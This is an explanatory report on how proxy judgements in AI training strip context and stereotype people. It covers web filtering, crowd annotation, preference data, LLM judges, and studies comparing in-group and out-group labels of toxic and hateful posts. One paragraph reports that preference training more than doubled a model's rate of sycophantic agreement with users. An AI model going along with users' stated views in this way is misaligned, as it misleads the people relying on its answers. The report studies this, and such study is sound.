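# Proxy judgement in AI training: how annotation, content mark-up and tuning strip context and stereotype people

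## Who judges on behalf of users when an AI model is trained?

A large language model is a program that produces text by predicting, piece by piece, which words are likely to come next. Developers build one in two phases. During pre-training, the model learns to predict text from a very large collection of documents, mostly from the web. During post-training, developers adjust it to behave like an assistant that answers questions, follows instructions and declines some requests. Both phases depend on a huge number of small judgements, such as which web pages are worth learning from, what a photograph shows, whether a sentence is abusive and which of two answers is better.

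Paid workers, researchers, small classifier programs and other language models make most of these judgements, rather than the people who will use the finished model or be described by it. These are *proxy judgements*, which a person or machine makes in place of the people concerned and developers then use as if those people had made them. This can be sensible when the proxy knows more, as a pharmacist judging an answer about drug doses knows more than most of the patients who would ask for one. Proxy judgement is harder to defend when the question is what a group finds insulting or how its members would describe themselves, because the label should then record the group's own view.

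### From web page to finished model

Judgement enters as soon as developers collect their material. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026), a disclosure under the EU's AI Act, lists more than ten trillion tokens of text (a token is a word or part of one) and more than a billion images. The crawled material includes captions, transcripts and "alt text", the short descriptions that website authors attach to pictures. Whoever posted a picture chose those words, and the person in the picture may never have seen them. Website owners can block OpenAI's crawler with a standard instruction file. People described on someone else's page have a slower option, which is to object to the processing of their personal information, but OpenAI's *How ChatGPT and our foundation models are developed* says this is available only in certain jurisdictions.

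The next step is filtering. OpenAI removes hate speech, adult content, spam and sites that aggregate personal information, among other things. FineWeb-Edu, an open dataset, shows how a filter of this general type works. Its developers gave Llama 3, a language model from Meta, extracts from a sample of web pages and told it to award each up to five points for educational value. The instructions, published in *The FineWeb Datasets* (2024), define this as usefulness for teaching "from primary school to grade school levels". Running a large model over the whole web would cost too much, so the developers trained a much smaller classifier to reproduce Llama 3's scores, and its scores determine which pages stay. They are treated as a measure of quality, although no teacher or pupil scored any of the pages.

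*Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?* (Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz, 2026) tested what such classifiers reward by having a language model rewrite 100,000 web pages in the style of Wikipedia, with instructions to keep the information the same. Average scores rose on all three classifiers tested (from 1.19 to 1.49 for FineWeb-Edu's), and roughly 5 to 7 per cent of the pages moved from below the usual cut-off to above it. Part of the problem is the teacher model. When three students each rated 100 pages by hand under the original instructions, their scores averaged 0.77 points lower than the teacher model's. The pages came from those where style had moved the classifier most, so the gap on ordinary pages may well be smaller. Many developers have no human comparison. *propella-1* (2026) released machine-made labels for over three billion documents and checked the labels against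 another model, Gemini-3-Pro. The paper acknowledges this dependency as a limitation.

For some tasks, developers rely on *annotators*, people they pay or ask to label, rate, rank or describe content. Annotators typically see one item at a time, with a set of permitted answers and a page of instructions, and developers treat the resulting labels as "ground truth", the answers that count as correct. *Discipline and Label* (Smart, Wang and colleagues, 2024) argues that this truth is a manufactured consensus, because the company that orders the labels writes its own values into the instructions and workers seldom have a way to challenge them. The paper also argues that most annotators live in the Global South and often label material from and about richer Western societies, though it concedes that reliable workforce statistics are hard to find because companies keep them private.

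Developers may also use human labels only to choose the classifier that labels the training data. *An Engineering Journey Training Large Language Models at Scale on Alps* (2026) describes this approach for Apertus, an open Swiss model. Volunteers labelled a small representative sample, which the developers used to compare several classifiers. They then used the best one to label the entire fine-tuning dataset.

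Post-training usually starts with example answers for the model to imitate. Early teams relied on people to write them. *Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on an openly documented model family from the Allen Institute for AI, reports that the family's larger reasoning model learned from about 2.25 million prompts. About 76,000 of these came from WildChat, a collection of real conversations between users and chatbots, and another model, DeepSeek R1, wrote the answers to them instead of people. The training examples therefore include users' questions without their opinions of the answers.

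Developers then need to know which answers are better. Usually, an annotator reads a conversation, compares two candidate replies and marks a preference on a scale, for instance from "A is much better" to "B is much better". Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, calls the resulting data "the proxy signal", since nobody can write down a formula for what people want. He notes that developers often reduce the scale to a win or loss, and that the winning reply may also be wrong, just less so than the other. People still do this work at the leading companies. Anthropic lists "preference selection" among its crowd workers' tasks in the system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1.

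In other cases, nobody compares the replies. For the Olmo 3 reasoning models, the developers paired a reply from a strong model with one from a very weak model and marked the strong model's as preferred. Another Olmo 3 preference set contains 125,000 such pairs, 125,000 pairs judged by GPT-4.1, and 10,000 longer conversations, according to *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026). During training on this set, the 7-billion-parameter model's rate of sycophantic agreement, meaning going along with the user's stated view, more than doubled. The strong-against-weak pairs alone produced a higher rate than the GPT-judged pairs alone.

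Many pipelines use the rankings to train a *reward model*, which can score any reply and so pools everyone's preferences into one number. Direct preference optimisation, the method in Olmo 3, skips this step and trains on the ranked pairs themselves. In reinforcement learning, the next stage, the model writes several replies to a prompt, each reply receives a score, and training shifts the model towards the kind that scored well. Olmo 3 checks some replies objectively, using reference answers for mathematics and test cases for code. For open-ended chat it uses a *language-model judge*, Qwen3 32B, a Chinese model run with its reasoning mode switched off. Qwen scores each reply's quality from 0 to 1, with no reference answer for comparison. The algorithm then subtracts the average score for that prompt, so a reply counts as good if it scored above that average.

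Feedback from a model that applies written principles, usually called "constitutional AI", is the furthest removed from users. *Apertus* (2025) documents a case in unusual detail. The project has a Swiss AI Charter of eleven articles, and its developers asked survey respondents how far chatbots should follow each one. Leaving out neutral answers, agreement averaged 97.3 per cent, which the developers took as a sign that the charter captures shared Swiss values. For controversial topics, they gave Qwen3-32B the charter, a question and a reply, and told it to rate the reply from 1 to 9 without thinking or explaining. They then ranked the best-scoring replies against each other and tuned Apertus on the result. The survey is decent evidence that people like the principles, but respondents never judged which particular answers are harmful, and people tend to disagree about that even though nearly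 everyone favours "preventing harm" in general. The developers tested the judge by having Qwen3-32B make good replies progressively worse and checking whether the scores fell accordingly, which does not show whether people would agree with its ratings either.

### Why developers use proxies

The simplest reason is that a model in training has no users. Lambert explains that preference data works best when the replies come from the model in training or a closely related one, and the public cannot see those replies before release. In its summary, OpenAI says that interactions with GPT-6 Astra itself did not go into its training, but that interactions with other products such as ChatGPT did, subject to users' settings and opt-outs. Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026), for Claude Opus 5, mentions chats from users who send feedback or otherwise allow the use of their data,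 and adds that the company may draw on its own employees' use of internal versions. Before a launch, employees are probably the closest a developer has to users, but they are hardly a typical sample.

Many new teams skip human preference data altogether, partly because it is expensive and slow to collect. Lambert puts a small contract at about $500,000, with weekly deliveries over six weeks, and buyers should expect to discard much of the first batches. A language model can rank replies within an afternoon.

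Privacy concerns also discourage developers from training on real conversations, which contain personal details and which developers need some legal basis to use. OpenAI lists support for "privacy-enhancing approaches" as one benefit of synthetic data, which models generate.

Someone also has to look at the worst content so that a filter can learn to recognise it. Hiring annotators spares users but moves the exposure to workers. Stanford HAI's *Exploring the Complex Ethical Challenges of Data Annotation* (2024) describes a worker who had to classify images of suicide without guidance or informed consent. The student who led the project had read of contractors earning $1 to $2 an hour, while OpenAI paid him $100 an hour to write difficult questions. One anecdote is little evidence of how common such treatment is, but it is a fair argument for letting machines do some of the judging. Requiring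 people to label everything about themselves would mean asking the targets of hateful or violent material to read it.

### Lost context and stereotypes

*Decontextualisation* means judging content without the speaker, audience, situation or purpose that gave it meaning. *Stereotyping* means treating a person as an instance of a generalised belief about their group. They are separate faults, though they often occur together and are easily confused.

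Suppose a Moroccan grandmother writes on a gardening forum, about the slugs in her lettuces, "I'm going to kill them all tonight." An annotator who sees only that sentence marks it as a threat. The annotator doesn't know who wrote it, so stereotypes about Moroccans or grandmothers play no part in the error. A second annotator reads the whole thread, understands the joke, and opens her profile, which mentions her career as an engineer, but still captions her photograph "traditional housewife". Showing annotators more of the conversation would correct the threat label but not the caption, because the second annotator already had the context and stereotyped her anyway.

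*Representational harm* is harm done by how people are portrayed, apart from any loss of goods or services. The caption is an example. If the forum bans the woman over the supposed threat, she loses a service, which is a different kind of harm. If a filter uses labels like that one to delete posts by people who write as she does, those people disappear from the training data. This is called erasure, and it is a representational harm even though it involves no stereotype.

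Research on language technology tends to use a simpler idea of stereotypes. In *Power(ful) Associations*, Devinney (2025) finds that the field commonly understands a stereotype as a strong association between a social group and an attribute, such as an occupation, and sorts associations into stereotypical and not. Drawing on media theory, Devinney distinguishes stereotypes from types, which are loose categories that leave room for variety, as "chair" covers many shapes. A stereotype rigidly defines which members of a group are normal and which are deviant, and helps to maintain existing inequalities of power.

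Devinney takes an example from StereoSet, a widely used test in which a model fills the gap in "Girls tend to be more ___ than boys". The dataset marks "soft" as the stereotype and "determined" as its opposite. Devinney objects that "determined" holds girls to another narrow ideal and implies that they need determination because they lack boys' natural ability. "Soft" is also a stereotype of white and East Asian women more than of Black women, who are stereotyped differently, as strong or angry. This is an opinion paper and does not measure how often such labels mislead. A definition that depends on power is also much harder to apply consistently to a million sentences than a list of associations. Devinney accepts that members of a group disagree about how they would like to appear, so replacing outsiders with insiders would not produce one correct label.

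The paper makes a stronger case about the loss of context. Annotators decide whether a text is stereotypical without full access to the setting it came from. Other researchers then download the dataset and reuse the labels without knowing who the annotators were or what shaped their judgement, and they can't tell from the dataset that this context is missing.

### What an annotator is for

Whether any of this counts as a mistake depends on what the developer wanted from the annotator, and developers rarely make that explicit. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, distinguishes three possible roles. (RLHF, reinforcement learning from human feedback, is the sequence of ranking, reward model and tuning.)

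Under *extension*, annotators give the answers that the system's designers would give if they had the time, so the designers can overrule an annotator they disagree with. Under *evidence*, annotators know something that the designers do not, either about the facts or about what a community thinks, so a disagreement gives the designers a reason to change their minds. Under *authority*, the annotators' decision binds the designers because the annotators are a sample of the public that acts as a "mini-legislature". Coyne does not think that a lone crowd worker has that authority. The pool of annotators has to be random or representative, and the designers probably have to agree to be bound by its decision.

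Each role calls for a different way of running the work.

| Role | Choosing annotators | Wording the question | Checking labels | Merging labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extension | People who tend to agree with the designers | "Which best fits company policy?" | Compare with the designers' own answers, or with other annotators | One verdict; disagreement is noise |
| Evidence about facts | People with relevant knowledge | "Given what you know, is this true?" | Agreement between annotators | One verdict is usually enough |
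| Evidence about a community's views | A representative sample, or people who know the community well | "Would most people find this offensive?" | Avoid tests of agreement | Keep the percentages |
| Authority | A random, representative sample | "Should the system be able to produce this?" | Avoid tests of agreement | Whatever rule is fair; majority vote is a starting point |

The roles conflict most directly when developers check annotations. Persistent disagreement among annotators is a bad sign if a question has one right answer, but if the aim is to learn how opinion divides, screening out the disagreement discards the result.

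Coyne finds all three roles in the published research. OpenAI's 2022 paper on InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, is an example of extension. Its researchers openly wrote that "we are aligning to our preferences", and they selected annotators for agreement with their own judgements, with 75 per cent as a soft threshold. Anthropic's research from the same year is an example of the evidence role. The researchers mostly let crowd workers interpret "helpful" and "harmless" for themselves and did not filter them by agreement. "Jury learning", also from 2022, is closer to authority because it requires developers to state which groups of annotators should decide a case, and in what proportion.

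A training pipeline can misrepresent people's views when it combines parts from different annotator roles. Suppose that 40% of a community find a certain joke offensive, and the designers do not. The developer recruits 100 annotators who mirror the community, tests them on items for which the designers wrote the correct answers, and drops those who disagree too often. This removes 30 of the 40 objectors. Only ten of the remaining 70 annotators call the joke offensive, so a majority vote returns "not offensive", and the reward model is trained on a label that omits the objectors' view. Each step looks like ordinary quality control, but if the developer then describes the result as what people prefer, it presents the designers' opinion as the public's, because the designers' test determined the result before the vote. Coyne calls this misattribution and warns of "responsibility laundering",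 in which blame for a bad output seems to pass to the annotators although the designers kept control throughout.

The InstructGPT team was open about whose preferences it was using, so this criticism applies less to it. But it told annotators to check that replies were "helpful, truthful, and harmless" without making clear by whose standard. Some may have guessed at company policy, while others relied on their conscience or their idea of public opinion. Coyne suggests that this sort of vagueness partly explains why annotators so often disagree. This is a plausible guess, which he leaves for experiments to test.

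Extension can still be the right choice. It keeps responsibility with the company, and Coyne considers it the natural role for matters of style, such as whether a chatbot should sound excited or neutral. He would use evidence about facts to judge whether a drug dose is accurate, evidence about community standards to judge what is offensive, and authority to decide whether a model should take a stance on a political controversy. He proposes splitting annotation into separate pipelines along these lines. He admits that this would take more computing and that somebody would still have to decide how much each pipeline counts when they conflict.

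AI feedback fits the scheme awkwardly. Coyne argues that choosing the principles is extension, because fairly specific principles carry the designers' preferences with them. Applying the principles is different, because the judging model draws on its training text for what a word like "harmful" covers, and that may reflect community standards, independent moral reasoning or a mixture. In a variant, "Collective Constitutional AI", a representative outside group chooses the principles, which moves some authority to the public. Apertus did this in part, by asking people to approve articles that the project had already drafted. Qwen3-32B still judged which replies satisfied those articles.

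## What changes when annotators judge a text without its context?

The annotator who took a joke about slugs for a threat had only one sentence to go on, which is normal in annotation. The screen usually doesn't show who wrote a text, whom they were writing to, what came before it or what the developer will do with the label. *Toxicity Detection* (Pavlopoulos, Sorensen and colleagues, 2020) lists ten public datasets of "toxic" language, which roughly means comments rude enough to drive people out of a discussion. For seven of the ten, annotators judged each text without any context.

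Annotators who judge a text without its context have to guess what is missing. Fleisig, Blodgett and colleagues (2024), in *The Perspectivist Paradigm Shift*, argue that these unstated assumptions may be an overlooked source of disagreement. Two people with the same values can give different labels because they pictured different situations. Fleisig and colleagues cite a survey of workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, about what would help with confusing tasks. Over half wanted more context, and over two-thirds thought it would help to know the purpose of the labels. Researchers mostly study the guesses indirectly, by supplying one missing piece of context and measuring how the labels change.

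### Earlier messages

In *Abuse is Contextual, What about NLP?*, Menini, Palmero Aprosio and Tonelli (2021) took 8,018 tweets from a widely used abuse dataset, each with at least one earlier tweet in its thread. Three Mechanical Turk workers read each tweet below its thread and marked it as abusive or not, and the majority vote decided the label. About three months later, workers from the same pool judged the same tweets without the threads. Workers marked 1,472 tweets (18%) as abusive without the thread, but only 800 (10%) with it.

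Many of the tweets whose labels changed were jokes. One user announces that in their next phone call they will ask whether someone is "fucking handling it, or fucking ignoring it", and another replies as the person on the other end, "I'm fucking hanging up now." Read alone, the reply looks like real anger. Workers who saw single tweets seem to have used swearing as a stand-in for hostility. The association between profanity and the "abusive" label was 0.77 without context and 0.39 with it, on a scale from 0 (none) to 1 (perfect).

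Menini and colleagues also report that longer threads made tweets look more harmless. They probably did, but by less than the raw figures suggest. Workers called 12% of tweets abusive when they could see one earlier tweet, and 6% when they could see more than five. But the tweets from long threads were milder to begin with, since workers who saw them alone flagged 14% of them, against 20% of those from the shortest threads. Seeing the thread cut the number of abusive labels by 56% for the long threads and 42% for the shortest.

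The overall fall may be larger than it would be on Twitter as a whole. The researchers could recover fewer than 40% of the dataset's abusive tweets, compared with 55% of the others, because users had deleted tweets or Twitter had suspended accounts. The missing tweets were presumably worse than average, which leaves a sample with more banter.

Pavlopoulos and colleagues found the opposite on Wikipedia's talk pages, where editors discuss articles. One group of workers judged 250 comments alone, and a separate group also saw the discussion's title and the previous comment. The toxic share rose from 4.4% to 6.4%, or from 11 comments to 16. Nine comments became toxic with context and four stopped being toxic, a split that chance could easily produce. The design may also have raised the share. Workers in a pilot had ignored longer contexts, so the researchers asked the second group whether the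 previous comment was more, less or equally toxic, and that question could have made them look for toxicity. In a larger experiment, however, the share also rose with context, from 0.6% of 10,000 comments to 1.5% of another 10,000.

The two results are compatible, because missing context can hide either a joke or an insult. Pavlopoulos and colleagues give the example of "nope, I don't think so", which looks harmless unless the reader knows that it answers "might it be that I am sincere?" Veiled insults like this are probably more common on Wikipedia, where editors have to stay civil, than among friends swearing at each other on Twitter. The starting rates also matter, because context can only clear texts that would otherwise have been flagged or expose texts that wouldn't have been. When annotators already flag 18% of texts, there are many to clear, but when they flag 0.6%, nearly all the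 change has to be an increase.

One Wikipedia editor wrote "Flaming gays? Or Burn a gay?" to ask how readers might misinterpret an icon of a flame above a gay pride emblem. Workers who saw the comment alone labelled it toxic.

Xenos, Pavlopoulos and colleagues (2021), in *Toxicity Detection can be Sensitive to the Conversational Context*, measured how context changed toxicity ratings for 10,000 comments from news sites. Around ten people had originally rated each comment alone, and five new annotators rated it with the previous comment in view. The share of raters who found a comment toxic fell for 24.3% of comments, rose for 9.6% and stayed the same for the rest. "Keep the hell out" sounds hostile alone, but not as a reply to someone asking for the title of "that 'hell out' movie". In contrast, 37% of raters found "oh Chuckie you are such a tattle tale" toxic when they saw it alone, compared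 with 80% of those who saw the comment it answered.

The paper describes its result as consistent with the Wikipedia study, although the Wikipedia figures rose and these mostly fell. The researchers also used different annotators, selected for high accuracy, so context may not explain the whole fall. Most of the changes were small, and only about 5% of comments switched between toxic and not toxic after rounding.

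So there is no general correction for missing context. Suppose a developer learns from the Twitter study that labels made without context overstate abuse, and scales down other estimates by the same ratio, 10 to 18. The estimate for the 250 Wikipedia comments falls from 4.4% to 2.4%, which is further from the 6.4% that annotators reported with context. Even on a site where the correction gets the average right, it doesn't show which comments are mislabelled, and a model learns from individual labels.

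Finding the texts that need context makes more sense than showing annotators the context for every text. Xenos and colleagues trained a model to predict, from a comment alone, how much its rating would change if annotators saw the context. They used it to pick 250 new comments, and clearly more of these were context-sensitive than in a random set of 250. Developers could use such a model to pay for the slower annotation with context only where it is likely to matter.

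Missing context can also make a classifier look better than it is. Menini and colleagues trained BERT, a language model from Google, on both sets of labels. On a 0-to-1 measure of accuracy, it scored 0.89 against the labels for single tweets, but no more than 0.77 against the labels from workers who had read the thread, even though BERT was then given the thread too. The gap remained when both datasets had the same number of abusive tweets. BERT probably scored higher on the context-free labels because the annotators had relied on swear words, a shortcut that a classifier can learn and use to reproduce most of their labels.

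### The speaker

The same words can be an insult from a stranger and ordinary talk among friends, as with reclaimed slurs. In *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, Sap, Card and colleagues (2019) tested whether a hint about a tweet's author changes the label annotators give it. They focused on tweets in African American Language (AAL), a rule-governed variety of English used by many Black Americans. In "I saw his ass yesterday", for example, "his ass" means "him".

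The experiment used 1,351 tweets and three separate groups of Mechanical Turk workers. The first group saw only the tweet. The second also saw which dialect software had detected, and the third saw the author's likely race, which the researchers had inferred from that dialect. When workers were asked whether an AAL tweet could be offensive to anyone, 42.5% of answers were "yes" in the first group, compared with 33.1% in the group shown the dialect and 30.1% in the group shown the race. Workers who saw the author's race were also less likely to find the tweets offensive to themselves (18.0% against 26.9% in the first group). Showing the dialect alone made a smaller difference to that question that was not statistically significant.

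Workers in the first group apparently read these tweets differently than they would have if they had thought the speaker was Black. But besides information about the author, the other two groups received instructions explaining that certain words are usually less toxic when a minority uses them, along with labelled examples, so part of the fall may come from workers following those instructions. Sap and colleagues add that workers may have wanted to avoid seeming prejudiced, and that about three-quarters of them were white.

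The hint is also a proxy. Not everyone who uses AAL is Black, and many Black Americans use it only sometimes or never. Workers could mark the software's guess as wrong, but they had only the tweet to check it against. The hint restores some context, and labels made with it may well be more accurate on average, but it does this by stereotyping the author as a typical member of a group that software has assigned them to.

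Another option is to record how the label depends on the speaker, without guessing who the speaker is. In *Ground-Truth, Whose Truth?*, Arhin, Baldini and colleagues (2021) relabelled 100 texts from each of three datasets in three ways. A "strict" label depends only on whether certain words appear, a "relaxed" label allows for situations in which the text would be acceptable, and a third label records whether it would be acceptable from a member of the group it mentions. Annotators could also answer "undecided", and sometimes did. The majority label for a text could change from one reading to another, which a single label would hide. The researchers did the labelling themselves, with at most five people per text, so the study demonstrates the format but does not measure how often the speaker matters. They also did not examine whether group members would agree with the labels. *ModelCitizens*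 (2025) varies both who annotates and how much of the conversation they see.

### The purpose of the label

Each of Coyne's three roles for annotators needs a differently worded question. In *Judging facts, judging norms*, Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues (2023) found experimental evidence that the wording matters even when the criteria are identical. They invented four simple rules: a dress code, a school meal policy, a list of dogs that an apartment building permits and a set of guidelines for online comments. Each rule prohibited three features, such as high sugar content in a meal. Each rule had 2,000 pictures or texts, and 20 Mechanical Turk workers judged each one under each condition.

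In the factual condition, workers said whether each of the three features was present, without knowing that a rule existed. The researchers counted any "yes" as a violation. In the other condition, workers read the rule, said whether the item broke it and then gave their reasons. The factual questions produced more violations under all four rules, although the two methods should logically agree. The average gap was below 8 percentage points for clothes and comments, and between 15 and 20 for meals and dogs.

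Three questions give a worker three chances to say "yes", which might explain some of the gap. But workers who knew the rule also reported 11 of the 12 individual features less often. Balagopalan and colleagues suggest that people give others the benefit of the doubt when a judgement could get someone into trouble. Wrongly saying that a skirt breaks the dress code, rather than just that it is short, may lead to an unfair punishment.

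The researchers also checked whether the rule had changed people's answers only by giving them a better idea of the situation. They told a third group, for instance, that the clothes were for an office or school, but still asked only about features. These answers also differed from the rule judgements. For comments, the extra context widened the disagreement, raising the share of texts with significantly different labels from about 4% to 10%. Describing the setting therefore does not replace telling annotators what the label is for.

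Models trained on the factual labels were similarly harsh and wrongly reported more violations. Their accuracy fell about as much as it did when the researchers added 20 to 40% random noise to the labels. The size of the effect in practice is uncertain because the rules were fictional and nobody faced a real penalty. The effect was also smallest for comments, the case most like moderation. But the mismatch is common in moderation, and Balagopalan and colleagues cite Perspective, Google's toxicity detector, which others use to enforce rules although it was built on factual labels.

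### Language-model judges

Language models can read a whole thread in seconds, but recent studies suggest that they use context differently from people, so replacing human annotators with them may not solve the problem. Yue (2026), in *"You" Is Not Toxic*, compared seven language models with human raters on news comments from the collection that Xenos and colleagues used, with 1.25 million comments in the largest test. All seven models flagged too many comments that address someone as "you". Claude Haiku 5.5, a small model from Anthropic, called "I recommend you also read this awesome article" toxic, but not the same sentence with "they". Among comments that the human majority considered harmless, Haiku flagged 12% of those without "you" and 51% of those with four or more such words. A single human rater flagged 6% and 10%, respectively.

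People use "you" more often deep in a thread because they are replying to each other. This makes toxicity appear to rise by 0.93 percentage points with each level of reply in Haiku's labels, while the human labels show a slight fall. Haiku and the human raters had both seen each comment alone. Adding the previous comment increased Haiku's error among replies from 1.29 points per level to 1.59, although it should have helped by showing that "you" is just the person being answered. The error of Anthropic's larger Sonnet 5.5 hardly changed, and Qwen2.5-7B, which had shown almost no such error, developed one.

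Human raters reacted very differently from the models. In the data from Xenos and colleagues, raters who saw the previous comment called 1.2% of replies toxic, compared with 7.2% for the original raters. The change of raters may explain some of that drop. But when the previous comment was shown, the tendency for toxic comments to draw toxic replies was also stronger in the human labels and weaker in every model's labels.

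Other kinds of context do help models. In *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not*, Alloula, Licini and colleagues (2026) asked 13 models to rate user requests as safe or unsafe. In one set, 194 English requests used slang or mentioned events from after July 2024, which were unlikely to be in the models' training data. A short explanation of the unfamiliar term raised average accuracy by about a tenth. On 779 requests in French, Arabic, Korean and Japanese, explaining regional terms did not consistently help, probably because most of the models could already interpret them. Irrelevant explanations did little harm.

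The models responded much less to changes in the rule. Alloula and colleagues rewrote the definition of "unsafe"; one version counted any mention of self-harm as safe and any mention of sexual content as unsafe. On the multilingual requests, the new definitions should have changed over 15% of the verdicts, but changed only 5% on average. Leaving out the definition barely affected accuracy under the standard policy, which suggests that the models were mostly applying what they had learnt in training. When the researchers kept the criteria but replaced "safe" and "unsafe" with "1" and "2", more than twice as many verdicts changed. The models could evidently apply the new criteria, but tended to revert to the old ones when the labels were "safe" and "unsafe".

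A model's labels can still be unstable. *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026) cites research in which labels for political text and hate speech shifted with cues about a political party, a place or the persona the model had to adopt. A developer who adds context to a model judge's instructions therefore has to test the effect, because the model may fail to apply a new policy and yet change its labels in response to an irrelevant detail.

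## Do outsiders judge content about a group as its members do?

Even an annotator who reads the whole conversation may misjudge it. People outside a group may not know which remarks its members find insulting, and they may hold beliefs about the group that affect what they regard as an attack on it. *In-group annotators* belong to the group that a text is about, and *out-group annotators* do not. *Whose Ground Truth?* (Denton, Díaz and colleagues, 2021) points out that developers often select crowd workers by the quality of their past work and pay little attention to their backgrounds.

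### Stereotypes in hate-speech labels

In *Hate Speech Classifiers Learn Normative Social Stereotypes*, Mostafazadeh Davani, Atari and colleagues (2023) looked for stereotypes in individual annotators, in merged labels and in the errors of trained classifiers. They used a theory from social psychology that stereotypes of groups vary mainly in warmth (how friendly and trustworthy the members seem) and competence (how capable they seem).

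In the first study, 857 American adults, about half Democrats and half Republicans, rated a typical member of each of eight groups, including women, Muslims, immigrants and liberals, on friendliness, helpfulness, peacefulness and intelligence. The first three ratings made up a warmth score, and the intelligence rating served as the competence score. They then read 56 posts from the social network Gab, seven about each group, and marked whether each post attacked the group's dignity. The researchers had picked posts that earlier annotators disagreed about.

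Participants found more hate in posts about groups that they considered intelligent. Each extra point on the eight-point intelligence scale was associated with 3% more hate labels, so someone who gave a group the top score would apply about 23% more than someone who gave it the lowest. Each point was also associated with about 25% lower odds of disagreeing with other participants. How warm they considered a group made no significant difference. The researchers suggest that people protect groups they respect and tend to ignore attacks on others. This is plausible, but people who think highly of a group probably differ in other ways too, and the study didn't test whether changing people's beliefs would change their labels.

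The second study used 27,665 Gab posts, each labelled by at least three of 18 trained research assistants. The researchers measured stereotypes by how closely the name of each group is associated with words for warmth and competence in the text of Wikipedia, instead of asking the annotators. "Man", for example, came closest to the competence words. As in the first study, annotators agreed more about posts that mention "competent" groups. But the effect on the labels reversed, and the majority was less likely to call these posts hateful.

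Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues offer two explanations. The research assistants were mostly young, educated and liberal, and their training emphasised what hate speech does to marginalised groups, which may have made them more alert to attacks on those groups. Alternatively, Gab users may attack these groups more often, in which case the labels could be accurate. The first study avoided this problem by using the same number of posts for each group. It also compared people who hold different beliefs about the same group, while the second study compared groups with each other.

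For the third study, the researchers trained three types of classifier on the Gab labels, 100 times each, and tested them on posts held back from training. All three were more likely to wrongly flag posts as hateful when the posts mentioned groups that are associated with coldness and incompetence in Wikipedia's text. The BERT-based classifier rarely flagged harmless posts that mention Buddhists, but always flagged those that mention bisexuals. The researchers found no consistent pattern in the hateful posts that the classifiers missed.

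A false alarm here means a departure from the annotators' majority vote, so the classifiers did not simply reproduce the labels they were trained on. BERT could have learnt the pattern from its pre-training text. However, the simplest of the three classifiers, which had no such pre-training, showed a weaker form of the same pattern, which suggests that the labelled posts were responsible for part of it. The three studies used different people and different measures of stereotypes, so they do not link any one annotator's belief to a classifier's error.

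### Members and outsiders compared

*ModelCitizens* compares how members and outsiders judge posts about eight groups that often face online hate in the United States: Asian, Black, Jewish, Latino, Mexican and Muslim people, LGBTQ+ people, and women. The researchers recruited 828 people through Prolific, a website for finding paid study participants, and collected about 40,000 ratings of 6,822 posts. Three members of the group a post was about and three outsiders rated it from 1 (benign) to 5 (extremely toxic), and scores above 3 counted as toxic. All six judged whether the post would be toxic to that group, so the outsiders were predicting the group's reaction rather than giving their own.

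All of these posts are machine-generated. The researchers took 2,520 from ToxiGen, an earlier collection of remarks about minorities. They then had GPT-4o, a language model from OpenAI, write a comment before and after each remark, once to make the setting harmful and once to make it benign. After removing the poor attempts, they had another 4,302 posts. In one of them, "All asians love kung fu movies" receives the reply "Kung fu movies are amazing. What's not to like?" Annotators may well react differently to real people with a history on a forum.

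Members and outsiders disagreed on 27.5% of the posts. The paper uses *missed harm* for posts that members find toxic and outsiders do not, and *amplified harm* for posts that only outsiders find toxic. Amplified harm was more common overall, particularly in posts about women and about LGBTQ+, Jewish and Black people. The paper suggests, but does not test, that Americans overestimate the harm because they have become especially sensitive about some of these groups. Outsiders more often missed harm in posts about Asian people. The two errors were about equally common in posts about Latino, Mexican and Muslim people.

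Some of the 27.5% would occur even if group membership made no difference. Suppose 60% of people, both inside and outside the group, would call a post toxic. The majority in a random trio would then call it toxic about 65% of the time, and two such trios would disagree 46% of the time. *Beyond Consensus* (2026), a survey of research on annotator disagreement, also cites a study in which individual annotators gave inconsistent answers about a quarter of the time. But chance alone should produce about as much missed harm as amplified harm, so the imbalances for women and for Asian people are better evidence of a real difference than the total is. The balanced figures for the other three groups could be mostly noise.

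Adding context reduced disagreement between outsiders and group members over posts about Asian and Black people, but increased it for the other six groups, mostly because outsiders missed more harm. Verdicts also tended to shift towards toxic for posts about Muslims, women and Black people, and towards harmless for posts about the other groups. These shifts depend partly on how convincing GPT-4o's harmful and benign contexts were, so they are a poor guide to the effect of real context.

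The researchers then tested moderation tools and language models available in 2025 on 669 of the posts, counting the in-group verdict as correct. They also retrained Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, on in-group labels for the remaining posts.

| Model | Accuracy, all test posts | Accuracy, posts with context |
|---|---|---|
| Perspective | 58.6% | 57.3% |
| OpenAI Moderation | 63.6% | 61.1% |
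| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 69.2% | 65.2% |
| o4-mini | 69.7% | 65.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 64.3% | 59.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, retrained | 75.2% | 74.5% |

Perspective did no better than a program that called every post harmless, which would be right roughly 60% of the time because about 40% of the posts in the dataset are toxic. The retrained model had the best average, but o4-mini did better on posts about Black people and Gemini did better on posts about Latino people.

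*ModelCitizens* recommends in-group labels as the gold standard, but its results support this less strongly than one might expect. The same model classified 72.3% of test posts correctly when retrained on out-group labels, and 74.9% when retrained on a majority vote of both groups. Out-group labels therefore produced nearly three-quarters of the improvement that in-group labels did. In-group labels led to about 19 more correct posts out of 669 than out-group labels, and only two more than the majority vote. The test also favoured in-group labels, because in-group annotators had supplied the correct answers.

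In *Reinforcing Stereotypes of Anger*, Dorn, Chance and colleagues (2025) had twelve annotators, including four of themselves, label the emotions in 875 real tweets from Los Angeles. Three of the twelve were Black speakers of African American Language (AAL), and they alone decided the final labels for tweets with many AAL features. The outsiders saw more disgust in these tweets than the three insiders did, and their labels depended more on profanity. The better emotion-detection models mostly agreed more with the outsiders. SpanEmo, one of the most popular models, wrongly detected anger in 25% of tweets with few AAL features and 60% of those with many.

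The outsiders in this study reported less anger than the insiders did, so the study does not support blaming SpanEmo's mistakes about anger on outsiders who stereotype Black people as angry. The 60% figure is uncertain because only one or two insiders labelled each of these tweets. Dorn and colleagues call their labels "silver" rather than "gold" because one or two people cannot represent a whole group.

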